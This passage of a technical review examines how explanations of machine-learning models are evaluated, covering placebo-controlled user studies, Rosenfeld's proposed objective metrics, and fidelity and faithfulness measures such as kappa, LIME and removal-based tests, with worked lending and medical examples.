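n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgements, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers. With 0.458 and 0.479, this gives

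n = 7.85 × (0.2482 + 0.2496) / 0.021² ≈ 8,900

Lukassen and colleagues had 240 judgements per group, which were not independent because they came from the same 60 weeks. Even with 240 independent judgements, a study could reliably detect only effects of about 13 points or more. In a study with people, 890 participants making ten decisions each would supply 8,900 judgements, but more would be needed because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Comparing answers to the same cases across groups can reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

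An effect this small can still matter. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would get 2,100 more of them right. But few research teams have the resources to detect it, so most placebo-controlled studies will confirm only large content effects.

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had 1,058 people guess the ages of strangers from photographs, most with the help of an AI's guess. Some participants also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the AI, and others saw a random map that mostly marked the background. The average error was 8.4 years with the AI's guess alone, 8.7 with random maps and 8.0 with real ones. The content effect, the difference between real and random maps, was an improvement of 0.7 years, which was not significant. The researchers had worked out their sample size in advance and, by their calculation, had a 93% chance of detecting a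 difference of one year. The real maps therefore probably did not help by much more than that, but the study could have missed a smaller benefit.

### Explanations that teach and explanations that only sound right

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found that the content of an explanation had an effect on people. They asked 189 participants, in three groups of 63, to decide at what age imaginary Americans should start drawing their Social Security pension to collect the most money over their lives. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also read placebo explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." Another group read real explanations, which the researchers call "actionable". For the same case, the real explanation added that the person would live long and should therefore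 wait for higher monthly payments. Participants then decided ten more cases without help, and they earned a bonus for accuracy.

On the test, people's answers were off by an average of 2.87 years with no explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.52 with real ones. The content effect was therefore a 0.53-year reduction in error from placebos to real explanations (p = 0.0025). The difference between real explanations and none was not significant (p = 0.073), so a study with only those two groups would have found no clear benefit on this measure. That difference was significant for bonus payments, which treated all errors of four or more years as equally bad.

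Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether the placebo and no-explanation groups were equivalent, and concluded that they were, to within half a year. But that margin is almost as large as the content effect of 0.53 years, so the placebos may have done a little harm. If so, part of the content effect comes from that harm rather than from a benefit of the real explanations.

Real and placebo explanations differed less clearly in people's ratings than on the test. People's satisfaction with the AI was the same for both, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues could show neither a difference nor equivalence in how much people said the explanations had helped them understand. All three groups also rated the practice section, and those who had read placebos were not significantly more satisfied with it than those who had read no explanations.

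### What makes a placebo fair?

The content effect depends as much on the placebo as on the real explanation. Ideally the two would differ only in what they tell the user about the case, but this is hard to arrange. Most placebos are either empty text or a real explanation taken from another case. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), an experiment with AI judges that look at images, includes both kinds.

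Placebo explanations are difficult to match to real ones in length. Eiband and colleagues used an 11-word placebo where the real explanation had 28 words. In one of the pension cases, the placebo had 33 words and the real explanation had 19, and participants were working against a time limit. Tone matters as well. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which emotional messages from LLMs persuaded people less than logical, unemotional ones. If the placebo is flat and the real explanation is well argued, the calculation will count the effect of good writing as an effect of content.

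Shuffling real explanations solves both problems, since the two groups then read the same texts, attached to different cases. But a shuffled text contains false statements about the user's case, and Shymanski and colleagues consider misleading or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. A shuffled text can also still contain useful information. In the electricity study, the texts could include the forecasting model's typical error, which is the same every week and helps users judge how far off a forecast is. Comparing real with shuffled explanations therefore measures only the value of information about the particular week.

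People may also notice that a placebo explanation is wrong. An explanation in the electricity study could include the forecast it was explaining, so a shuffled one could include a figure that did not match the forecast on display. Chu and colleagues' random maps were just as easy to recognize as wrong, and some participants remarked on them. Even so, people rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones.

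Other people respond less favorably to flawed explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image-classification experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), participants who saw explanations that made little sense to humans underestimated the system's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about the Eurovision Song Contest. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanations.

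A clumsy placebo can lower trust, which makes the presence effect negative and the real explanation look better than it is. If trust is 3.0 without an explanation, 2.6 with a clumsy placebo and 3.0 with the real explanation, the content effect is 0.4, although the lender gains no trust by showing the real explanation. A study therefore needs a group without explanations as well as the placebo group. Researchers can also ask participants, after the last decision, whether the explanations seemed to fit. These steps don't remove the researcher's own bias, because someone who wants a method to succeed can now choose a weak placebo instead of an easy task.

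### Content can persuade too

Even with a placebo control, researchers can mistake persuasion for help. The random highlights in Papenmeier and colleagues' tweet experiment were in effect a placebo. With the most accurate model, faithful highlights led people to copy the model's mistakes more often than random ones did. This difference, the content effect, was harmful (0.19, from few observations). Researchers need to calculate the content effect separately for right and wrong advice.

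Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, distinguished right advice from wrong but had no placebo group. They showed high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an LLM's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each answer that participants judged correctly. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answers, while each of the others also saw either the LLM's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

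| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. People who saw the full reasoning accepted far more right answers and no more wrong ones, and the gap between the two rates (21.0 points) was as wide as with two-sided arguments (20.8). The result for one-sided arguments fits the conclusion better, since they also raised acceptance of wrong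 answers, but only by 3.8 points. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, chance alone could easily produce that rise, or the 7.3-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments.

A placebo group would have helped to interpret the result for full reasoning. People may have followed the steps and found errors, or the long text may only have slowed them down and made them think harder about the problem. Showing some participants the reasoning from a different problem could distinguish these possibilities.

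### Useful, but true of what?

If real explanations lead to better decisions than a well-matched placebo, and people accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice, then the improvement did not come from blind agreement or from the presence of text alone. This answers much of Rosenfeld's objection to user metrics, at least for measures of behavior. Satisfaction and trust ratings remain poor evidence, because real explanations may get higher ratings than placebos only because people liked what they read.

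An explanation's content can affect decisions without describing the model. The 40% rule could help officers more than a placebo would even if the lender's black box ignored debt, because debt helps predict who can repay. Likewise, in the pension study, the advice that long-lived people should wait would have helped participants however the calculator had arrived at its answers.

A fourth group could help show where the benefit came from. Its officers would learn that heavy debt makes repayment less likely, with no claim about how the black box works. If they decided as well as the officers with the 40% rule, the benefit would have come from a fact about borrowers. If the officers with the rule did better, their beliefs about the black box would have helped them, but those beliefs could still be wrong. To check them, someone has to compare the rule with what the black box does.

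## What did the proposal for objective metrics say, and does it hold up?

Rosenfeld's six-page paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and reports no experiments, so the proposal depends on its definitions and arguments.

### A cancer detector without explanations

In Rosenfeld's example, an imaginary company, XYZ, has built a black box that looks for cancer in medical images. Radiologists succeed 97% of the time and the black box 99.5%. The radiologists would catch the cancers the black box misses, so the two together could ideally find every case. But the black box gives no explanations, and radiologists often trust it when they shouldn't. XYZ wants to know whether explanations would help, which explanation is best, and how to measure bias if the black box makes mistakes only on cancers in one ethnic minority.

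XYZ could show radiologists several explanations and compare the radiologists' decisions and satisfaction with each one. Rosenfeld objects most strongly to this method when the explanations are supposed to prove that a system is legal, ethical or safe. For that purpose, he wants a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation that does not follow the black box's real logic gives no grounds for calling the black box safe or unbiased, however much the radiologists like it. When the goal is trust or better decisions, he accepts that the quality of explanations can vary by degree.

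Adding a placebo group can't answer this objection when XYZ wants to prove that its system is safe or unbiased, because an explanation may help users and still misdescribe the black box.

### The four metrics and their penalties

Rosenfeld calls his four metrics D, R, F and S.

| Metric | What it measures | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| D | Difference in task performance between the black box and a transparent alternative | None; the difference, δ, is the result |
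| R | Number of rules in the explanation | λ × (rules − c), or zero if there are c rules or fewer |
| F | Number of input features used to build the explanation | λ × (features − c), or zero if there are c features or fewer |
| S | Stability of the explanation when the data change slightly | λ × (1 − similarity) |

Researchers subtract the penalties from task performance. The constant c is a free allowance, and λ is the price of each rule or feature beyond it. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, an explanation with five rules costs

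0.005 × (5 − 1) = 0.02

so a transparent model that is right 95.5% of the time would score 93.5%. If c were 5, the penalty would start only at the sixth rule.

For F, Rosenfeld suggests c might be about seven, based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how much information people can handle at once. He would count a combined feature as one if the intended users understand it as well as a simple one. For example, an edge in an image could count once even though it contains many pixels.

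To calculate S, researchers resample the data several times, build an explanation from each sample, and compare the results. They can do this with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose one sample of the lender's data gives an explanation based on debt, income and years in job, and another gives debt, income and postcode. They share two of four items, so their similarity is 0.5. With λ = 0.02, the penalty is 0.01. Here λ is the penalty for complete instability, while in R it is the penalty for one rule, so a sensible value for one metric may be far too large or small for the other.

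R is based on a preference for simplicity. Rosenfeld assumes that fairly simple rules can describe the world, but an explanation of a complicated black box may be short only because it leaves things out. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues also cite a study in which people preferred complex explanations that mentioned several causes. The experiments on persuasion showed that people's preferences prove little about an explanation's quality, but Wachowiak and colleagues reasonably conclude that we should not assume that simpler is better in every setting.

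A more basic problem is that R, F and S can all give a perfect score to an explanation that has no connection to the black box. If the lender issues the rule "Deny if shoe size exceeds 45" whatever the data, R and F don't penalize it because it is one rule about one feature, and S doesn't because its similarity is always 1.

Rosenfeld mentions a test that would detect such an explanation, though he doesn't include it in S. Researchers shuffle the right answers in the training data, train the model again and build a new explanation. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. Rosenfeld mistakenly treats a lack of similarity between the explanations as the bad sign. Without this test, D is the only one of the four metrics that could show that the shoe-size rule doesn't describe the black box.

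### Three meanings of δ

Many designers use black boxes because they expect better performance, and D is meant to show whether the improvement is worth the loss of transparency. Rosenfeld writes that if XYZ's black box is right 99.5% of the time and a transparent model is right 95.5% of the time, δ would have to be less than 0.04 to justify using the black box.

That sentence makes no sense if δ is the measured performance gap, because the gap is exactly 0.04 and a smaller one would weaken the case for the black box. The sentence works only if δ is the largest accuracy loss that XYZ would accept to get a transparent model. The transparent model is four percentage points less accurate, so XYZ should keep the black box if it would accept a loss of only two points, and switch if it would accept five.

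Separate letters remove the confusion. Let g be the measured gap and w the largest loss of accuracy that XYZ would accept. Then XYZ should use the black box if

g > w

In a second example, a model that uses constructed features is right 99% of the time. This shrinks the gap to 0.005, so the black box is justified only if XYZ is unwilling to give up half a percentage point of accuracy.

Rosenfeld also uses δ to test whether an explanation and a black box are the same. In checks of law, ethics or safety, he takes any δ above a trivial amount to mean that they differ and that the explanation probably has no benefit. If δ is zero, he calls the two models equivalent and recommends the more transparent one. Here δ must be the measured gap, because if it were the performance XYZ would give up for transparency, a zero would mean that XYZ placed no value on transparency. Whether the gap can show that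 two models are equivalent is a question of arithmetic.

The proposal is also unclear about which models D compares. The introduction compares the black box with the logic presented as its explanation, which would usually be a surrogate. The detailed definition compares the black box with the best transparent model anyone has found. By that definition, D would be the same for every explanation XYZ might show its radiologists, so it could not help the company choose an explanation.

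### Equal accuracy does not mean equal decisions

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. In the table, the lender's black box is still wrong about applicants C and I, and a new rule is wrong about D and G. The two models agree on the other six applicants and are right about all of them.

| Applicant | Right answer | Black box | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | deny | approve | deny |
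| D | approve | approve | deny |
| G | approve | approve | deny |
| I | approve | deny | approve |

The black box and the rule are each right about eight of the ten applicants, so the performance gap is zero, but they disagree about four. If the lender replaced the black box with the rule, accuracy would stay the same, which supports Rosenfeld's advice to choose the transparent model when the gap is zero. But those four applicants would get different decisions, and anyone who used the rule to explain the black box's decisions would be wrong about all four.

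Simple limits show how far apart two such models can be. Let a and b be their accuracies on the same cases, with two possible answers. Let x be the share of cases that only the first model gets right, and y the share that only the second gets right. The models disagree when exactly one of them is right, so the disagreement rate is x + y. The difference between their accuracies is x − y. It follows that

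|a − b| ≤ disagreement rate ≤ 2 − a − b

The lower limit holds because x + y can't be smaller than the difference between x and y. The upper limit holds because every disagreement involves a mistake by one of the models, and their mistake rates are 1 − a and 1 − b. If a and b add up to at least 1, the models reach the upper limit when they are never wrong about the same case. Two lending rules that are each right 80% of the time can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of cases.

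A low disagreement rate guarantees a small performance gap. If a surrogate disagrees with the black box in 2% of cases, their accuracies can't differ by more than two percentage points. The disagreement rate is also easier to measure, because the lender doesn't need to know which applicants would have repaid.

D works better with XYZ's figures, because models that are nearly always right can rarely disagree. Two models with accuracies of 99.5% and 95.5% must disagree on between 4% and 5% of cases, so the 4-point gap is a good guide to how often they do. Even then, the few disagreements may fall on the cases that matter most. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show cancer. One model misses five of them, the other misses the remaining five, and neither makes any other mistakes. Both label 99.5% of the scans correctly, so the gap is zero, but they disagree about every scan that shows cancer. The same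 could happen with the ethnic minority that XYZ raises concerns about.

Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) describe explanations as a way to distinguish how the models in such a set behave. Explanations can do this only if models that perform equally well can still behave differently.

### What happened when researchers measured both

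Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing D in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*. They trained four models to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and built a small decision tree to imitate each one. They then measured each tree's fidelity and its "performance degradation", which is the performance gap divided by the average of the two accuracies. The table converts degradation back into the performance gap.

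| Model | Model's accuracy | Performance gap | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.844 | 0.027 | 0.135 |
| Logistic regression | 0.850 | 0.033 | 0.105 |
| Random forest | 0.849 | 0.034 | 0.144 |
| XGBoost | 0.874 | 0.055 | 0.124 |

The gap and the disagreement rate rank the models differently. The neural network's tree looks like the best imitation when judged by the gap, but it disagreed with its model in 13.5% of cases, more than the trees for logistic regression and XGBoost did. If Munoz and colleagues calculated both measures on the same people, the network alone was right in about 8% of cases and its tree alone in about 5%. These cases mostly cancelled out, leaving a gap of less than 3 points.

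All four trees were about 82% accurate, so the gap depended mainly on the original model's accuracy. XGBoost had the largest gap because it was the most accurate model, even though its tree had the second-highest fidelity. A company could therefore shrink the gap by making its black box less accurate, without improving the explanation.

A second test, on US crime data, gave a more extreme result. The models predicted numbers, so Munoz and colleagues compared errors instead of accuracies and recorded a degradation of zero whenever the tree did at least as well as its model. The neural network's degradation was zero, but its tree's fidelity was only 0.480, the lowest of the four. In this test, fidelity was one minus the average relative difference between the tree's predictions and the model's, so the tree's predictions differed from the network's by 52% on average. The network was also the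 least accurate of the four models, so a tree could easily match its performance. These figures come from the results tables because the running text misquotes some of them.

Two datasets are enough to show that the problem arises with ordinary models and data, not only in examples built to produce it, but not how often the gap misleads in practice. Wachowiak and colleagues also distinguish performance from faithfulness in principle. They discuss D as a measure of performance, and write separately that neither users' perceptions nor performance metrics can establish whether an explanation is faithful to a model.

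### Can an objective metric be biased?

Rosenfeld argues that because his metrics do not depend on the task or on the method that produced the explanation, they "cannot suffer from any confirmation bias". They do avoid the user's bias. For example, the number of rules in an explanation is the same whether or not a loan officer agrees with them.

The researcher's bias is harder to avoid, because someone has to choose the metric and its constants. Suppose a developer uses R to compare two transparent models. Model A has 12 rules and is right 95.5% of the time, while Model B has 4 rules and is right 94% of the time.

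| Constants | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.001, c = 1 | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| λ = 0.005, c = 1 | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| λ = 0.005, c = 12 | 95.5% | 94.0% |

A developer who favours Model B can choose the second row, and one who favours Model A can choose either of the others. Neither has to falsify anything. This is much like picking a user task that suits the developer's own method.

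D leaves similar room for discretion because it compares the black box with the best transparent model "observed". A company that wants to keep its black box can try only one small decision tree and report a large gap, while a critic who spends a month improving the tree will probably report a smaller one.

Rosenfeld also relies on users to set the constants. He suggests user studies to decide how large a δ is justified and to choose λ, and calls for further studies of c. If user studies suffer from confirmation bias, that bias can affect the constants. His rule for combined features also requires finding out what users understand. He compares his metrics to the NASA-TLX questionnaire, for which he cites a study of "subjective mental workload".

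User studies might show how many rules people can follow, but not how much accuracy a hospital should give up to have one rule fewer. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) says more generally that a measurement does not come with a threshold for what is acceptable, and concludes that "metrics come from policy". Wachowiak and colleagues cite Rosenfeld's proposal as an example of metrics that people often call objective, although choosing, adjusting and weighting them is "still very subjective". It is also doubtful that the metrics should be used regardless of the task. According to *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022), no single metric suits every explanation, because explanations serve different roles and audiences.

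Researchers can limit this bias as in user studies, by publishing their choices before they see the results. They can also report where a ranking changes. With c = 1, Model A ranks higher if λ is below about 0.0019 and Model B ranks higher if it is above, so a reader who knows how much weight she gives each rule can choose between them. Computed metrics have an advantage here because anyone with the models can repeat the calculation with different constants in seconds, while repeating a user study requires new participants.

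In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of computed metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) partly agree with Rosenfeld's criticism. They write that human evaluation is prone to confirmation bias, especially when a system's own developers carry it out. But they still call it the gold standard for testing whether explanations help people, and recommend computed metrics for the separate question of whether explanations are faithful.

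### Which parts later researchers used

Later researchers have mostly credited Rosenfeld for the simpler metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. They list his paper among 51 that measure the size of an explanation, and credit it with the free allowance c, but don't list it among the 34 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) sorts most metrics into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. R and F would belong under complexity and S under robustness, but a performance gap doesn't clearly fit any of the six.

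Munoz and colleagues likewise cite Rosenfeld for features, rules and stability, but not for the performance gap, which they also measured. For one metric, which closely follows his method for calculating S, they resampled the census data, rebuilt each decision tree and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the features used. The averages ranged from 0.189 for the neural network to 0.317 for logistic regression, so a slightly different sample often produced a tree that used quite different features. With λ = 0.02, S would subtract only 0.016 for the neural network's tree, so a small λ can easily hide a serious weakness.

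Researchers define stability in different ways. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) defines it as getting a similar explanation after a slight change to the data being explained, and notes that researchers disagree on how to calculate it. Rosenfeld instead resamples the data from which the explanation is built, so an explanation could pass one test and fail the other.

Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2024), in *X-SHIELD*, chose other metrics because they considered Rosenfeld's specialised in explanations made of rules, while they needed to evaluate scores for the importance of each input. They used five metrics from an earlier framework called REVEL. Two of these compare the explanation's output with the black box's, one on the case being explained and the other on similar cases. Sevillano and colleagues present their choice as covering the areas that Rosenfeld considered important,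 but their metrics measure fidelity directly and leave out the performance gap.

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, reached a similar set of metrics without citing Rosenfeld. They trained neural networks on 15 public datasets and used five methods to extract rules from each network. They then calculated eight metrics for each set of rules:

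- completeness, the share of cases that the rules cover
- correctness, the share that the rules get right
- fidelity to the network
- robustness, which is how well the rules' outputs withstand slight changes to the inputs
- the number of rules
- the average number of conditions in a rule
- the share of possible answers that at least one rule gives
- the overlap between rules

No method was consistently best across the eight metrics. On 14 of the 15 datasets, a statistical test found no significant difference in the methods' overall rankings, and on the remaining one, it found weak evidence that one method was worse than the rest. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on every dataset, but it produced very large rule sets, including one with 150,534 rules. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, R would subtract about 753 from an accuracy that can't exceed 1. A penalty that rises steadily with each rule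 therefore works only for short explanations, and someone has to decide when an explanation is too long to score.

The results on the census data also show that rule sets with similar performance gaps can differ in how often they match the network. C4.5Rule-PANE's rules were right 81.1% of the time and those from another method, TREPAN, 81.0%, so their D values would be nearly the same. But C4.5Rule-PANE's 1,152 rules disagreed with the network in only 2.1% of cases, while TREPAN's nine rules disagreed in 10.0%. A person who has to read the rules would probably prefer TREPAN's, while an auditor checking the network for bias has good reason to want C4.5Rule-PANE's.

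Across all 15 datasets, fidelity and correctness were strongly correlated. Vilone and Longo explain that most of their networks were fairly accurate, so rules that copied them closely were accurate too. This makes sense, since rules that rarely disagree with a network must be about as accurate as it is, but it doesn't make correctness a safe substitute for fidelity.

The number of rules can also be misleading. On data about credit card customers in Taiwan, TREPAN produced only three rules, which R would penalise by just 0.01 at the same λ, but they averaged more than 12 conditions each. Vilone and Longo's separate measure of rule length captures this, and F might too if the conditions involve different features.

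Another method, RxREN, produced a single rule with one condition for the same customers. The rule gave everyone the same answer, so it could not separate customers who would default from those who would pay. It was still right 77.9% of the time, because that answer was right for most customers. The network's reported accuracy on its validation data was 74.7%. If the two figures are comparable, the network has no advantage over the rule, and D counts in the rule's favour. With c = 1, R and F impose no penalty, and the rule's robustness was 0.99. A rule that is useless to a lender would therefore score well on Rosenfeld's metrics. Vilone and Longo's count of the answers given does expose the problem, since the rule gives only one of the two possible answers. Their fidelity measure does not, because the network also gave most customers that answer and so agreed with the rule in 92.5% of cases.

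## How is fidelity measured, and can a high score mislead?

The rule that gives every credit card customer the same answer looks faithful because its fidelity is 92.5%, but the rule shows nothing about how the network tells customers apart. Researchers measure fidelity in several ways, and each gives high scores to some poor explanations.

### Counting matching answers

For an explanation that gives its own answers, such as the lender's 40% rule, researchers count matches with the black box, using cases that they did not use to build the explanation. If the outputs are numbers, such as probabilities of default, exact matches are rare, and researchers often calculate

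R² = 1 − Σ(model − surrogate)² / Σ(model − model's average)²

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs exactly, while an R² of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the model's average output.

A surrogate with an R² of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variation in a network's outputs unexplained, and that 5% may contain everything the network learned that a simpler model could not. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that high-fidelity surrogates for networks that predict numbers failed to recover the networks' advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. Two models that rarely disagree must have similar accuracy, but the small gap that remains can still be the black box's whole advantage.

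### When one answer is common

Suppose the lender's black box approves 90 of every 100 applicants. The explanation "always approve" then doesn't explain any of the refusals, yet it has a fidelity of 0.90, the same as the 40% rule had on the original ten applicants.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement to expect by chance, c, if the explanation and the black box kept their overall approval rates but decided independently of each other:

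κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

For "always approve", chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0. The table also includes a second explanation, which predicts some approvals incorrectly but most of the refusals correctly.

| Explanation | Matches on 90 approvals | Matches on 10 refusals | Fidelity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A rule that finds most refusals | 80 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

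On fidelity alone, the useless credit card rule scores higher than the 40% rule. But its kappa is zero, as it is for any explanation that always gives the same answer. The 40% rule had a kappa of 0.78 on the original ten applicants, where the black box approved seven and the rule approved six, making chance agreement 0.54.

Researchers also use the F1 score, which combines the share of an explanation's positive answers that match the model with the share of the model's positive answers that the explanation reproduces. A rule that always gives the most common answer can still score well unless researchers count the rarer answer as positive. For example, "always approve" has an F1 of 0.95 if approvals are the positives and 0 if refusals are. The simplest safeguard is to report agreement on refusals separately, since refused applicants are most likely to ask for an explanation.

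### Agreement near one case

A single rule may be too crude for a complicated black box, but a simple description may still work for applicants who resemble one person. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built the explanation method LIME on this idea. To explain the refusal of applicant H, the lender would

1. create thousands of variants of her application by changing its details at random
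2. record the black box's output, f(z), for each variant z
3. give each variant a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from H's real application and σ sets how quickly the weights fall
4. fit a linear model, g, that uses only a few inputs and makes the sum of weight × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the explanation, and the sum in the last step measures its local infidelity. A variant at distance σ/2 gets a weight of 0.78, while one at 2σ gets 0.02. An error of 0.1 on the near variant therefore adds more to the sum than an error of 0.5 on the far one. LIME makes the variants by deleting words from text or greying out patches of images.

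This kind of explanation can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that labeled newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on new messages. LIME showed that one prediction depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned a coincidental link between the word and atheism.

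A high local fidelity score does not show that an explanation holds for the whole model. If applicant A's debt is 12% of his income, small changes to his debt may not change the model's output, so LIME may give debt almost no weight even if debt decides most refusals. The form of an explanation also limits how faithful it can be. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia photos as retro, no selection of image patches can explain why. If the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the fidelity of each explanation and showing the estimate to the user.

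The score also depends on how researchers generate the variants, and it favours LIME, whose coefficients are chosen to fit such variants. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* gives an example in which a model estimated one person's probability of being a frequent caffeine user at 0.72. LIME's explanations had an average local fidelity of 0.762, compared with 0.375 for SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a model's output and a reference output among the inputs. Yet for the person's own data, SHAP's simplified model was off by about 0.05 and LIME's by about 0.22. Local fidelity measures how well an explanation describes the model's behaviour on nearby inputs, which SHAP is not designed to do.

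Small software mistakes can matter more than the choice of method. In the work for *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed the direction of every local model and turned positive fidelity negative. The researchers noticed this during development and added a test using a black box whose output they knew would rise with one of its inputs.

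### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

When an explanation only marks inputs as important, researchers test it by changing the inputs and measuring how s, the model's score for its original answer, changes. This score could be the probability of "deny", for example. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight tests for such explanations, including the seven below.

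| Test | What researchers do | What they calculate | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the marked inputs | Fall in s | High |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the marked inputs | Fall in s | Low |
| AOPC | Remove inputs, most important first | Average fall in s | High |
| Insertion | Restore inputs, most important first | Average s along the way | High |
| PGI | Alter the important inputs at random | Average size of the change in s | High |
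| PGU | Alter the other inputs at random | Average size of the change in s | Low |
| Infidelity | Alter inputs by random amounts | Average of (predicted fall − actual fall)² | Low |

Of these measures, infidelity tests an explanation's numbers most strictly. If an explanation assigns 0.02 to each percentage point of debt, cutting debt by ten points should lower the score by 0.20. If the score actually falls by 0.12, the explanation is off by 0.08, and the squared error is 0.0064.

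The tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose one explanation attributes a refusal to debt, another attributes it to missed payments, and the black box responds as follows.

| What the black box sees | Score for "deny" |
|---|---|
| The whole application | 0.90 |
| Everything except debt | 0.40 |
| Everything except missed payments | 0.70 |
| Only debt | 0.20 |
| Only missed payments | 0.35 |

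Removing debt lowers the score by 0.50 and removing missed payments lowers it by 0.20, so debt is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. Keeping only debt lowers the score by 0.70, while keeping only missed payments lowers it by only 0.55, so missed payments are the better explanation by sufficiency. The rankings could differ this way if debt mattered mainly in combination with another feature, such as a short time in the current job.

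Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the others in this way. They argue that the contradictions are not measurement errors. If an explanation lists debt as an important input, readers could take it to mean either that the refusal depended on debt or that debt alone was enough for a refusal. Researchers therefore have to decide how people will read the explanation before they can choose a test.

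Credit law narrows the choice somewhat. American lenders must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that starts from the profile of an approved applicant. The procedure switches factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, averages each factor's effect over every possible order, and reports the factors with the largest effects. The result depends on the comparison profile, and the guidance gives two examples, comparing the applicant either with people at or just above the passing score or with all applicants. The same person could fall furthest short on debt in one comparison and on years in the job in the other.

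Most of these tests can also miss a reason when another reason would produce the same output by itself. If the black box refuses anyone who has high debt or missed payments, and an applicant has both, removing the debt doesn't change the decision. An explanation that named only debt would score zero on comprehensiveness, although debt alone was enough for the refusal.

### Applicants who could not exist

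Suppose researchers test an explanation that names debt by setting an applicant's debt to zero but leaving her monthly debt repayments at $900. No real application looks like this, and the black box was trained on real applications, so its training did not determine how it should handle an impossible one. If its score falls, the test cannot show whether the missing debt or the strange combination caused the drop. Deleting words from sentences or covering parts of photos with grey patches causes the same problem.

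Two black-box models could agree on every real applicant but respond differently to artificial inputs, so the same explanation would score well for one and badly for the other. Someone can exploit this to hide how a model makes decisions, by building it to discriminate against real people but give unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP sends it.

Researchers can avoid unfamiliar inputs by removing the marked inputs from the data and retraining the model, as in a procedure called ROAR. But they then measure a new model, which may have learned to use other inputs instead.

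### Scoring explanations on real cases only

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called AXE that uses only real inputs and needs no "ground truth", meaning an explanation already known to be correct. The score is meant to take account of both the case and the model, and to stay the same when the model's behaviour changes on inputs unlike the real data.

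Some older scores fail the first of these requirements. Researchers often treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation and check whether another explanation ranks the inputs in the same order. This check gives the same result whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although the second input hardly matters in one model and matters almost as much as the first in the other.

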